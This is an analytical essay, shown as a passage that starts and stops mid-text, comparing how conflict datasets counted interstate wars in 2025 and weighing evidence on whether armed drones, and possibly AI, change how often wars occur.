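Under COW's rules, 2025 would probably have one interstate war, which began in 2022, and no new ones. Supporters of the decline-of-war position can say that seven of the eight conflicts were far smaller than the wars on earlier lists. Critics can reply that governments in four parts of the world chose to attack another state in a single year, and that nobody could have known beforehand how far the fighting would spread.

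### Who counts as a government

Three of the eight conflicts are interstate only because UCDP defines a government as the party that controls a state's capital (Pettersson). The Houthis hold Sanaa, so UCDP treats them as Yemen's government, although nearly every other state recognizes a rival one. The Taliban hold Kabul, so their clashes with Pakistan are also interstate. A dataset that required wide diplomatic recognition would count only five interstate conflicts.

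Israel has bombed Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, and the Houthis. Both are allies of Iran that hold territory and fire missiles at Israel, but only the fighting with the Houthis adds to the interstate count, because Hezbollah does not control Beirut, Lebanon's capital.

*Global trends in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also found that interstate conflicts doubled in 2025, but from three to six. It leaves out Israel's conflict with Syria and both conflicts with the Houthis, and it adds one between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. UCDP classes the Congolese fighting as a civil conflict in which Rwanda supports the rebels with troops. HIIK counted at least 4,546 deaths in that conflict in 2025. If UCDP had classed it as interstate, it would have been one of the year's deadliest conflicts between states.

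| UCDP's interstate conflicts, 2025 | On SIPRI's list | HIIK's rating | 1,000 combatants killed in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | Yes | War | Yes |
| Iran–Israel | Yes | War | Probably not |
| India–Pakistan | Yes | Limited war | No |
| Cambodia–Thailand | Yes | War | No |
| Afghanistan–Pakistan | Yes | Not among its wars or limited wars | No |
| Israel–Syria | No | Not among its wars or limited wars | No |
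| Israel–Yemen (Houthis) | No | Not among its wars or limited wars | No |
| United States and Britain–Yemen (Houthis) | No | Limited war | No |

### Eight conflicts among 195 states

The world had about 70 states in 1948, 165 in 1987 and 195 in 2025. The eight interstate conflicts in 2025 come to 4.1 per 100 states.

The nearest earlier peak is in the 1980s. Uppsala University's 2025 release called the 2024 figure of four interstate conflicts the highest since 1987, so 1987 had at least four. It would have taken seven in 1987 to match the 2025 rate per state. The 2025 figure is therefore probably high compared with the late Cold War, even after adjusting for the number of states.

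Relative to the number of states, the 2025 total is not unusual compared with the 1940s. In 1948 India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir, Israel fought its Arab neighbours, and India invaded Hyderabad, a princely state that had refused to join it. The rate for that year is 4.3 conflicts per 100 states if Hyderabad counts as a state, slightly more than in 2025, and 2.9 if it does not.

Dividing by pairs of states removes the doubt about Hyderabad. The roughly 70 states of 1948 form about 2,400 pairs, and the 195 states of 2025 form about 18,900. Two conflicts in 1948 would be 0.08 per 100 pairs, twice the 2025 rate of 0.04. The number of conflicts in 2025 was therefore a record, but the chance that a given pair of states would fight was not. Counting only relevant pairs would probably narrow the gap between the two years.

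### The 2024 record that disappeared

A year earlier, UCDP had announced a record number of state-based conflicts. Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025), in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*, reported 61 in 2024, up from 59 in 2023. Rustad's report on 2024 called the year "a historic peak". But Rustad's 2026 edition describes the 65 conflicts of 2025 as six more than in any earlier year, which implies a previous record of 59, not 61.

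According to the version history that UCDP publishes with its data, the 2026 release removed two Somali conflicts from 2024, one between the government and the regional state of Jubaland and the other between the government and the Islamic State. This lowered the 2024 count to 59. The release made no such change to 2023, so the two years now have the same count, and the rise that Davies and colleagues reported no longer appears in the data.

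An argument from the 2025 release that some technology was still driving up the number of conflicts would have relied on two entries that UCDP removed a year later. The record for 2025 is much less likely to be undone by revision, because its lead of six is well outside the range of past changes. In the eight annual updates from 2019 to 2026, UCDP left its count for the latest year unchanged four times, raised it by one three times and lowered it by two once.

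The interstate record is more vulnerable to revision because the yearly counts are so small that one or two added conflicts can change which year ranks highest. UCDP has sometimes added interstate conflicts years after they occurred. Its 2021 release added fighting between India and Pakistan in 1994 and 2013.

Revisions change estimates of deaths more than counts of conflicts. Davies and colleagues put deaths from organized violence in 2024 at almost 160,000. In the 2026 release, the figure for 2024 is about 187,000, which is 17 per cent higher. The 244,600 deaths of 2025 are about 53 per cent above the figure first published for 2024 and 31 per cent above the revised one. Pettersson thinks the true toll is very unlikely to be below UCDP's best estimate but may well be above its high estimate, so later revisions will more often add deaths than remove them. A newly published year will therefore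 tend to look too peaceful beside older ones, and part of any apparent fall in deaths at the end of a series may disappear a year later.

Readers of Rustad's reports could also disagree about whether violence spread to more countries in 2025. The 2025 edition counted 36 countries with a state-based conflict in 2024. The 2026 edition counts 35 in 2025 but describes this as an increase, so its revised number for 2024 must be below 35. Removing the two Somali conflicts cannot explain the revision, because Somalia was still at war with the militant group al-Shabaab. Some other change in the data or in how countries are counted must be responsible.

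### Several conflicts in one country

The number of conflicts has grown faster than the number of countries that have them. PRIO, the Oslo institute that publishes Rustad's reports, counted five each in Myanmar and Israel in 2025. More than half of the 35 countries with conflicts had at least two, according to DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026).

Some of this is real fragmentation, and some arises because UCDP defines a conflict by what the parties are fighting over. UCDP counts at most one conflict a year over who rules a country, however many groups fight for power, but it can count a separate conflict over each disputed territory. It treats the Islamic State's claim to territory as a separate issue in each country, and its version history mentions such conflicts in nine countries, including Tunisia, the Philippines and Tajikistan. When a local armed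 group pledges loyalty to the Islamic State, one conflict can become two without any increase in fighting.

### Why other counts range from 40 to 359

Other organizations published very different totals for the same year. Escola de Cultura de Pau, which generally requires about 100 deaths a year or a serious effect on the population, counted 40 armed conflicts. It treats the Houthis' fighting with Israel, the United States and Britain as one conflict, while UCDP counts two.

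HIIK counted 359 conflicts, but 138 involved no violence. It rates each conflict by scoring weapons, troop numbers, deaths, refugees and destruction in a single region and month. The top score for deaths requires more than 60, and the top score for personnel requires more than 400 fighters. A short border battle with heavy weapons and mass evacuations can therefore rank as a war, as the one between Thailand and Cambodia did. HIIK lists 28 wars, compared with UCDP's 13. HIIK also rates the confrontation between the United States and Venezuela as a limited war, while UCDP does not list it as an interstate conflict.

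The International Committee of the Red Cross put the number of armed conflicts at about 130 in 2025, and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, tracks more than 110. Both apply international humanitarian law, which sets no minimum number of deaths for a conflict between states. Any use of armed force by one state against another counts, as does a military occupation that meets no resistance. Violence between a government and an armed group, or between two armed groups, counts only if it is prolonged and the groups are organized. The legal counts are closer in scope to UCDP's combined total of 140 conflicts, 65 state-based and 75 non-state. The match is rough because lawyers would probably not classify some fights between drug gangs as armed conflicts.

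Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a non-governmental monitoring organization, counts individual incidents. *Measuring the Impact of Armed Conflict on Population Health* explains that an incident doesn't have to cause any deaths to be counted. BTI Blog treats ACLED's total of more than 200,000 violent events as confirming UCDP's count of 65 conflicts. But a single long war can produce tens of thousands of events, so the number of events can rise sharply while the number of conflicts stays the same.

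| Source | What it counts | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escola de Cultura de Pau | Armed conflicts, usually with 100 deaths or more | 40 |
| SIPRI | States with an armed conflict on their territory | 49 |
| UCDP | State-based conflicts with at least 25 deaths | 65 |
| Geneva Academy | Armed conflicts in international law | More than 110 |
| Red Cross | Armed conflicts in international law | About 130 |
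| HIIK | Political conflicts, violent or not | 359 |
| ACLED | Single violent events | More than 200,000 |

Conflict datasets differ in their trends as well as their totals. UCDP's interstate count doubled in 2025, while HIIK's stayed at 60. HIIK already listed the quarrel between Thailand and Cambodia as a non-violent dispute, so when it turned into a war, its rating rose from 1 to 5 but the count did not change. Rustad also attributes part of the rise to latent border conflicts that turned violent. On HIIK's evidence, governments did not have more disputes with one another in 2025, but more of those disputes were deadly.

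Death counts also moved in opposite directions, with SIPRI's falling about 4 per cent, from 249,000 to 238,000, and UCDP's rising about 31 per cent. Most of the difference is probably due to how many killings of civilians each recorded, and when. UCDP's count of deaths from one-sided violence rose from 14,200 to 76,500, mainly because of the massacre that followed the fall of El Fasher in Sudan. Without those deaths, UCDP's total fell slightly, from about 173,000 to 168,000. UCDP's increase therefore came mainly from the killing of civilians in one war, and is not evidence that fighting between armies became deadlier.

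### Whether the eight are separate events

The rise from two interstate conflicts in 2023 to eight in 2025 looks too large to be chance. If interstate conflicts were equally likely in both years, the chance that eight or more of the ten would fall in 2025 is about 5.5 per cent, the same as the chance of at least eight heads in ten coin tosses.

That calculation treats the eight conflicts as independent, but they are not. Israel is a party to three and Pakistan to two. The Houthis began attacking ships and firing at Israel after the Gaza war started in October 2023, and the United States and Britain carried out strikes in response. The same war brought Israel and Iran into direct combat. Israel's campaign in Syria followed the fall of Assad, whose ally Hezbollah had been badly weakened by Israel. Counting these four conflicts as one regional war leaves five separate events in 2025. If the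 two conflicts of 2023 were unrelated, the chance of a split at least as uneven as five to two is 23 per cent. Counting Pakistan's two conflicts as one as well makes the split four to two and raises the chance to 34 per cent.

These groupings are rough, and others are defensible. Pakistan's conflicts with India and Afghanistan, for example, have different histories, though Pakistan accuses both neighbours of supporting militants. The choice of years also biases the test, because 2025 drew attention for having the most interstate conflicts in eight decades and 2023 was a low year. A fairer comparison would use the average of many earlier years and count Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a conflict that began in 2022 and continued.

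The rise matters even though the conflicts are clustered. Wars that spread from one country to the next are dangerous because they are connected, and PRIO quotes Rustad's warning that connected conflicts are harder to resolve. But clustering limits what researchers can infer about causes from the number. If four of the eight conflicts grew out of one war, any explanation of why that war began and spread will appear to explain half of the year's record total, even though researchers have only one case to test it on.

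Several causes fit the rise equally well. Seven of the eight conflicts had a nuclear-armed state on at least one side, but this is weak evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners, because Israel accounts for three of the seven, and Russia, the United States and Britain have had such weapons since the 1940s and 1950s, long before the rise. The spread of armed drones fits the dates better, but so does almost anything else that changed in the early 2020s.

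The article that accompanied the 2026 release, by Davies, Pettersson and Magnus Öberg, offers a political explanation. Bartlett quotes its argument that the United States is turning against the order it built, and that the record supports those who see the end of the Pax Americana. Asked whether the Trump administration had made wars worse, Pettersson said that the data could not establish a direct causal link between American policy and the increase, and that the upward trend began before the administration. Her caution is right, and it applies equally to the article's broader claim, because the count alone cannot show whether the increase came from a weakening international order or from the spread of the war in Gaza.

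### Interstate fighting in 2026

The United States and Iran went to war in 2026, which Rustad describes as a continuation of the previous year's regional escalation. Provisional UCDP figures for January to June, processed by Our World in Data, show 39 state-based conflicts. Of these, 36 were civil conflicts and the other three were probably between states. The deaths recorded as interstate include some in Russia and 71 in Pakistan. Only one conflict in the Middle East is not a civil conflict, so UCDP seems so far to have recorded the fighting with Iran as a single conflict, regardless of how many states are involved.

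UCDP adds a conflict only once its deaths for the year pass the threshold, so a count of three interstate conflicts in June does not mean the number has fallen from eight. The count can only grow during the year unless coders reclassify a conflict. The total for all state-based conflicts rose from 31 after three months to 39 after six. Provisional figures are also often too low.

Who counts as a government has mattered more since the 2025 release. In the same provisional data, deaths in Lebanon reached 1,377 after three months of 2026 and about 4,350 after six, and they are classed as part of a civil conflict. If Hezbollah held Beirut as the Houthis hold Sanaa, UCDP would record an interstate war there, and its count of interstate conflicts for 2026 would already be higher.

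## Whether armed drones make conflict more frequent

Armed drones spread quickly in the years before the record number of interstate conflicts in 2025. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, report that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and that 91 armed groups launched drone attacks, up from six. The weapons range from remotely piloted aircraft that carry missiles to hobby quadcopters that drop a grenade. Researchers disagree about whether armed drones make fighting more common, and the answer depends heavily on whether one counts disputes, conflicts or wars.

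### Cheaper attacks and milder replies

Drones let governments use force without risking a pilot. The United Nations' disarmament research institute warns that this can make force look low-risk and so lower the political threshold for using it (UNIDIR 2023). *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, officials and voters were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

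Schwartz, Chin and Bartos make a similar argument about civil wars. A commercial drone costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and a military helicopter several million, so rebels who could never afford an air force can now attack from the air. In Myanmar, an engineer working in a cave builds drones for one rebel force, using 3-D printing and parts from Chinese models. Drones also let foreign governments support a side without risking their own troops. But governments can use drones to spot a rebellion early. The article gives examples of each effect but no statistical test.

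Lin-Greenberg argues that the absence of a crew also keeps clashes small, an effect he calls remote-controlled restraint. A government that loses a drone has less reason to weaken the enemy's forces and feels less anger than one that loses a crew, so it retaliates less. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

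Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, expected drones to matter little between states, because air defences could shoot them down. They expected the states that then had armed drones, almost a dozen, to keep using them mainly against terrorists and domestic opponents. According to CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, Fuhrmann thought that drones watching a contested border might even promote peace somewhat, by reducing each side's uncertainty about the other. The point about air defences was reasonable for the small fleets of slow aircraft that states had in 2016, but it is much weaker now that armies use cheap drones by the thousand.

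Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *Cheap fights, credible threats* that drones make threats more believable. A state can keep up drone attacks for years at little cost and can promise precise punishment, so its opponent has less reason to hope the attacks will stop. She supported this with a survey of 259 foreign military officers, who found costly threats less credible than theorists had assumed. Her claim concerns future drones that can survive in defended airspace, and she expected them to work best against states and groups that lack such drones. Kelly Grieco and Wesley Hutto disagree, at least about terrorist groups. In an abstract quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), they argue that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it hard to convey what the attacker wants, or to assure the target that obeying will end the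 strikes.

If Zegart is right, more threats would succeed without a fight. COW would still record every explicit threat between states as a militarized dispute, so the number of disputes could rise while the number of clashes fell.

### Seven wargames

Lin-Greenberg tested his argument with 28 people who had military experience. He assigned them at random to seven teams of three to five, and each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre during a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia. In the scenario, Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over Dakastan, a US ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunian territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that its crew of four had died. Every other detail was the same, and each team had 30 minutes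 to recommend a response.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One officer remarked, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Still, several members of these teams worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft.

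Only seven games were played, but all three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that they were exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, giving them a similar scenario and a five-step scale of responses from no action to a limited airstrike. The officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot had been rescued.

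The design limits what the games can show about war. All the players were American, nobody played Katunia, and the scenario stopped after one decision. Elected leaders may also weigh public anger more heavily than officers do. Most importantly, the side that showed restraint was the one that lost the drone. A strike that kills soldiers on the ground gives their government the same reason for anger whether or not the attacking aircraft had a pilot. In January 2024 a militia drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

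Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, adds evidence that drones make incidents more common. According to a critical note by Alnajar, officers in one of the book's surveys were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian Shahed drone than an equally threatening crewed jet. Russia's 2025 flights into NATO airspace fit this pattern. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that NATO countries typically try to shoot down the drones but merely intercepted three fighters that entered Estonia.

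### More disputes and fewer wars

*The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi 2026) summarizes a 2026 talk in which Lin-Greenberg predicted that drones would make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. If he is right, the number of disputes should rise, but the number of wars could fall, because that number is the number of disputes multiplied by the chance that each becomes a war.

In Harrison and Wolf's data, about one dispute in twenty was a war. At that rate, a group of states with 100 disputes in a decade would have five wars. If drones doubled the disputes to 200 but cut the chance of war to 1 per cent, the group would have two wars. If they cut the chance only to 4 per cent, it would have eight. Drones reduce the number of wars only if they cut the chance of escalation by a larger factor than they increase disputes.

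Nobody has measured either effect well enough to calculate the net effect for real states. Alnajar rightly objects that Lin-Greenberg never combines the two effects to judge overall violence, and that he studies single incidents but gives advice about whole conflicts. Incidents also build on one another. In February 2018, an Iranian drone flew into Israel from Syria. Israeli jets bombed the site that had controlled it, Syrian forces shot down one of the jets, and Israel then reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. The heaviest attack followed the loss of a crewed aircraft, which supports Lin-Greenberg's argument, but the exchange began with a drone.

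Lin-Greenberg does not claim that drones prevent war, and he describes his predictions as probabilities. Alnajar notes that Lin-Greenberg also concedes in the book that drones leave rivals less room for a negotiated settlement, which would make some wars more likely.

### How the datasets record drone incidents

Three kinds of incident show how much the choice of dataset matters. COW's dispute data end in 2014, so how it would classify later incidents has to be inferred from its rules.

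On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, and nobody died. The World (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. COW's rules for disputes cover force directed at another state's property, so the shootdown would be a use of force at hostility level 4. Neither UCDP nor COW's list of wars would include it, because there were no deaths.

Which state is recorded as the initiator of the dispute would depend on the drone's location, which is contested. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014*, treat a border violation as a display of force and name as initiator the state that took the first militarized action. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which would make the United States the initiator. The United States said the drone was over international waters, which would make Iran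 the initiator. The United States responded with a cyberattack, which is not on the codebook's list of militarized actions.

If a state uses a drone to kill five members of an armed group in another country with that country's consent, COW would record no dispute, because the force is not directed at that country. Without consent, the strike violates the country's territory and probably counts as a use of force. A coder could still decide that the target was only the group, though a formal protest would make a dispute entry more likely. But governments do not always reveal what they have agreed to. Pakistan publicly condemned American strikes that, by many accounts, it had privately allowed.

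UCDP counts the deaths whether or not the local government consented to the strike, but consent can affect which conflict they are assigned to. If the local government is fighting the same group and invited the strike, the five deaths would normally be added to that civil conflict. If the attacking state has its own dispute with the group, the deaths count towards a separate conflict, which UCDP records once it reaches 25 deaths in a year. Neither conflict is classed as interstate unless the group controls the capital, as the Houthis do in Yemen.

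A single drone strike is far too small to count as a war in COW, and even a long campaign might never qualify. Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*, put the number of American drone strikes against suspected terrorists since 2001 at more than 14,000. A state that fought only with drones could kill thousands of people and still fail COW's test for taking part in a war, because it would risk so few soldiers.

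If two states exchanged drone strikes that killed 30 people, COW would record a dispute at level 4, the same level as a shootdown without deaths, but not a war. UCDP would record an interstate conflict if the states were fighting over territory or government and at least 25 of the deaths were battle-related and fell in one calendar year. If the attacker had deliberately targeted ten civilians among the 30, only 20 deaths would count towards that threshold, too few to meet it.

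| Incident | COW disputes | UCDP | COW wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state shoots down a surveillance drone; nobody dies | Use of force, level 4 | Nothing | Nothing |
| A drone kills five members of an armed group, with the local government's consent | Nothing | Five deaths, usually in an existing civil conflict | Nothing |
| The same strike without consent | Probably a use of force, level 4 | Five deaths, possibly in a separate conflict with the group | Nothing |
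| Two states exchange drone strikes that kill 30 | Use of force, level 4 | Interstate conflict, if 25 deaths qualify | Nothing |

Even a thousand incidents like the Global Hawk shootdown would therefore not change UCDP's count, so the rise in its interstate conflicts in 2025 cannot come from harmless clashes between drones and air defences. COW's war list would include none of the four kinds of incident, so a researcher who relied on it would find that drones had no effect, however many such incidents occurred.

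Even COW's count of disputes might rise less than the number of incidents. Its coders start a new dispute only after more than six months without an incident, so if one army shoots down a drone at a border every week, they record one long dispute. Drones would add disputes mainly between states that previously had few. Braumoeller's count could fall, because he kept only uses of force that the other side answered with force. If governments stop retaliating for lost aircraft because nobody was on board, those incidents drop out of his data, and states appear less willing to fight.

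Event data do not solve the problem, because ACLED (2026) puts air-to-ground attacks by drones and by crewed aircraft in one category. If an air force replaced its jets with drones and flew the same missions, the category's total would not change, and a rise in the total could come from either type of aircraft.

### Terrorism in eighteen countries

The best-known cross-national result on drones concerns terrorism. In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied all eighteen countries that acquired armed drones between 2001 and 2019. They used annual counts of terrorist attacks and deaths in each country from the Global Terrorism Database. Their methods included two-way fixed effects, which compare each country with its own average and remove changes that affected every country in the same year. According to Schwartz and Fuhrmann's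 summary, they also controlled for civil war, income, type of government, American counterterrorism aid and terrorism in neighbouring countries.

In the main analysis, acquiring armed drones was associated with about six fewer attacks (35 per cent) and 31 fewer deaths (75 per cent) a year. This implies that a typical country would otherwise have had about 17 attacks and 41 deaths a year. The size of the fall varied between models, and Schwartz and Fuhrmann are more confident that attacks and deaths fell than in how much they fell.

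Two studies of American strikes in Pakistan suggest the opposite. *The drawbacks of drones* found that strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Anouk Rigterink compared strikes that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that missed, reasoning that whether a strike hits is largely a matter of luck. According to Political Science Now, her data cover 379 strikes from 2004 to 2015, 137 of them aimed at an individual leader. She found that terrorist attacks rose in the six months after a hit, relative to the months after a miss.

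These findings can all be true because the studies measure terrorism in different places. The eighteen-country study counts attacks in the country that owns the drones, while the Pakistani studies count attacks in the country where another state's drones strike. Drones could both make the United States safer and make Pakistan more dangerous. Rigterink's design provides more convincing evidence of causation because chance decided which leaders survived, but it covers only one campaign.

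None of these results shows whether armed drones make war more frequent. A government that uses drones against an armed group may suffer fewer bombings but push the fighting past UCDP's threshold for armed conflict. The same campaign would then appear as a fall in terrorism in one dataset and as a new armed conflict in another.

### A test on crises between states

Fewer studies test how drones affect conflict between states. *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung 2024), a master's thesis at Duke University, examines whether small states with combat drones had fewer or more crises from 2000 to 2020. It uses data from the International Crisis Behavior project, which records a crisis when leaders perceive a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a greater chance of military hostilities. Because a crisis can occur without any fighting, this measure can capture threats that drones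 deter as well as fights that they start.

The thesis finds no significant effect. In the simpler model, with 3,182 yearly observations of pairs of states, a pair without drones had a crisis in 3.8 per cent of years, and the estimated rate with drones was 0.7 percentage points higher. Given the margin of error, the result is compatible with a rate with drones anywhere from about 3.1 per cent (nearly a fifth lower) to about 5.9 per cent (more than half higher). Hung suggests that drones may deter attacks on some small states while encouraging others to attack, so the effects cancel out. That is possible, but a test with so little statistical power would probably also miss a moderate effect in one direction.

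Hung used only pairs of states that had at least one crisis in the data. This excludes pairs that could never fight, but also rivals whose drones might have prevented any crisis.

### Which states buy drones, and when

Governments with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat are more likely to seek drones. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that the type of government also matters.

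Comparing states with and without drones can show an effect where none exists. Suppose that 40 states face a serious threat and clash with a neighbour in 10 per cent of years, while 160 others do so in 1 per cent. Twenty of the threatened states and eight of the others buy drones, which do not change how often they clash. The 28 owners will clash in about 7.4 per cent of years and the other 172 states in about 2 per cent. Drone owners clash more than three times as often only because threatened states are more likely to buy drones.

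Comparing each country with its own past, as the eighteen-country study did, removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, but not of other changes within a country around the time it acquires drones. If a government buys drones because it is preparing to attack, conflict will rise after the purchase even if the drones have no effect. The comparison can also make drones appear to reduce conflict when they don't. A country that buys them after an unusually bad year of terrorism will probably see fewer attacks afterwards, because very bad years tend to be followed by better ones. Pakistan acquired armed drones in 2015, a year after it began a major ground offensive against militants, so a before-and-after comparison could include some of the offensive's effect in the estimate for drones.

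A more convincing study might use changes in supply. Hung dates the rapid spread of armed drones to China's entry into the export market. If a country obtained drones mainly because a seller appeared, its purchase is weaker evidence that it was planning for conflict, although sellers also choose their customers.

Researchers must also decide whether a state becomes a drone power when it acquires any drone, acquires an armed one, or first uses one in a strike. More than 80 countries operated drones of some kind when Lin-Greenberg's article appeared in 2022. By 2019, eighteen countries had acquired armed drones and eleven had used them in a strike. The three definitions can produce different answers from the same history. For example, a hypothetical state might buy surveillance drones in 2010, buy armed drones in 2015 and first fire one in 2017, with border clashes in 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2017.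 All four clashes came after it bought surveillance drones, but only the last came after it bought armed ones.

| Date used | Clashes before, from 2000 | Clashes from that date to 2019 | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drone, 2010 | 0 in 10 years | 4 in 10 years | Drones brought conflict |
| First armed drone, 2015 | 3 in 15 years | 1 in 5 years | No change |
| First strike, 2017 | 3 in 17 years | 1 in 3 years | Conflict almost doubled |

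Dating a state's possession of armed drones from their first use in combat is a problem because the first year of possession then nearly always contains a conflict. Hung chose this date because public records of purchases are poor and because a weapon can deter only opponents who know about it. Both reasons are fair, but under this rule a state whose drones deterred every attack, and so were never used, would count as having none.

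The date chosen for a state's adoption of armed drones matters for Ukraine, which first used a Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone in combat in October 2021, in its war with Russian-backed separatists. Russia invaded four months later. If adoption is dated from first use in combat, the invasion counts as a war that began soon after a state adopted armed drones, although Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014.

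### Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* lists "four major interstate wars" in five years in which armed drones played a dominant and perhaps decisive role: Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. The wars in Libya and Syria were mainly civil wars with foreign intervention, which UCDP does not count as interstate. Calling all four interstate makes drones look more closely tied to war between states than they would in the main datasets.

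The stronger evidence that drones can cause wars comes from Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenian forces had held the region, which is internationally recognized as part of Azerbaijan, since a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked in September 2020 and won back much of what it had lost in six weeks. Its Turkish drones destroyed about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment, according to Schwartz, Chin and Bartos. Azerbaijan also used old crop-dusting planes as decoys, which tricked Armenian air defences into revealing their positions. Hung treats the war as evidence that drones encourage small states to attack. This is plausible, because a government has more reason to fight if it expects to win with few losses.

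The 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war is a single case, and it came after three decades of conflict with repeated border fighting. Azerbaijan also had Turkey's support as well as its drones. To show that drones made war more frequent, a researcher would need to know whether Azerbaijan would have attacked without them. *The drone revolution?*, which reviews the debate about this war and others, is mostly about whether drones decide who wins. Even if they do, their effect on how often wars begin is uncertain, because a state that expects to lose may give way before any fighting starts.

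Coders would also classify the six-week war differently depending on whom they treated as Azerbaijan's opponent. If the opponent was Armenia, it was an interstate war. A study of drones and interstate war would leave it out if the opponent was the self-declared government of Nagorno-Karabakh, with Armenia in support, because it would then be a civil conflict with outside intervention.

The evidence from Ukraine concerns how armies fight. Goxho (2026), in *No Monopoly Left*, contrasts American drone use after 2001, when a Predator might circle for hours before firing one missile at a chosen target, with the war in Ukraine, where two mobilized armies use up drones as fast as artillery shells. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos reported in early 2025 that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Ukrainian officials have attributed about 70 per cent of casualties to drones. That share could rise simply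 because drones had replaced shells, and it does not show whether the war would have begun without drones. Russia planned its invasion around tanks, missiles and crewed aircraft.

Drones may well have made the war longer. Constant surveillance makes surprise attacks difficult, and cheap, precise weapons make crossing open ground dangerous, so neither army can advance far. A longer war adds no onsets, so this effect would appear only in a count of ongoing wars. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos also expect drones to prolong civil wars in this way and suggest Sudan's is an example.

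Drones can also spread a war to new areas without increasing the number of wars recorded. In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have used drones to strike Port Sudan, more than 1,000 kilometres from any territory they hold, according to a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). UCDP would add deaths from these strikes to the existing conflict.

Long range may have a larger effect on the number of interstate conflicts when it lets distant enemies fight directly. The Houthis and Israel are well over 1,500 kilometres apart, and the Houthis could hardly have attacked Israel without long-range drones and missiles. Braumoeller's strictest measure, which counts only neighbouring states as able to fight, would leave this pair out. If drones let many more distant pairs fight, a rate based on neighbours would miss the new conflicts. A rate based on all pairs would include them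 but could not show that more states had become able to reach one another.

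## Whether AI will change how often wars occur

Armed drones spread unevenly, so researchers can compare states that had them with states that did not. They have much less to compare for artificial intelligence (AI), and most published work on its effect on war is prediction. In 2025 and 2026, some writers predicted that AI would make conflict more likely, and others that it would make conflict less likely. These predictions concern different events, from border clashes to nuclear war, so two that seem contradictory can both come true.

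### Claims that AI will make war more frequent

Some of the most serious claims concern preventive war, which a state starts because it expects a rival to grow stronger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses competition to build this kind of AI, roughly a system that matches people at most valuable tasks. In it, Miles Brundage argues that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller adds that fear of a disarming strike guided by AI could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically unrealistic.

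These writers have in mind a great-power war or an attack on a rival's AI facilities. But sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations could stay covert, and COW's coders cannot record a dispute between two states if nobody knows which state was responsible. A preventive campaign could therefore go uncounted.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that governments would go so far. Without concrete evidence, policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if they saw a rival's systems improving very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that writers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. It proposes that a leading state could lower the risk by showing that it would not use its advantage to overrun others.

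*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) extends the familiar argument about drones that governments may fight more readily when they risk fewer of their own people. It also warns that AI-enabled operations short of open fighting could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between. Lower risk to a government's own people would mainly add small conflicts, whereas skipping steps would raise the share of crises that become wars.

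*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, names arms racing, misjudgement and speed as the dangers. Governments can count an opponent's warheads but not its AI capability, so they may exaggerate it, as Americans did with the imagined "missile gap" of the Cold War. Hypersonic missiles that use AI to manoeuvre could also cut the time to respond to a suspected nuclear strike from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The commentary concerns nuclear war between states, which has no past cases for calculating a base rate.

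Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars deserve more attention because AI may make them more likely to draw in great powers. One of their models multiplies four quantities:

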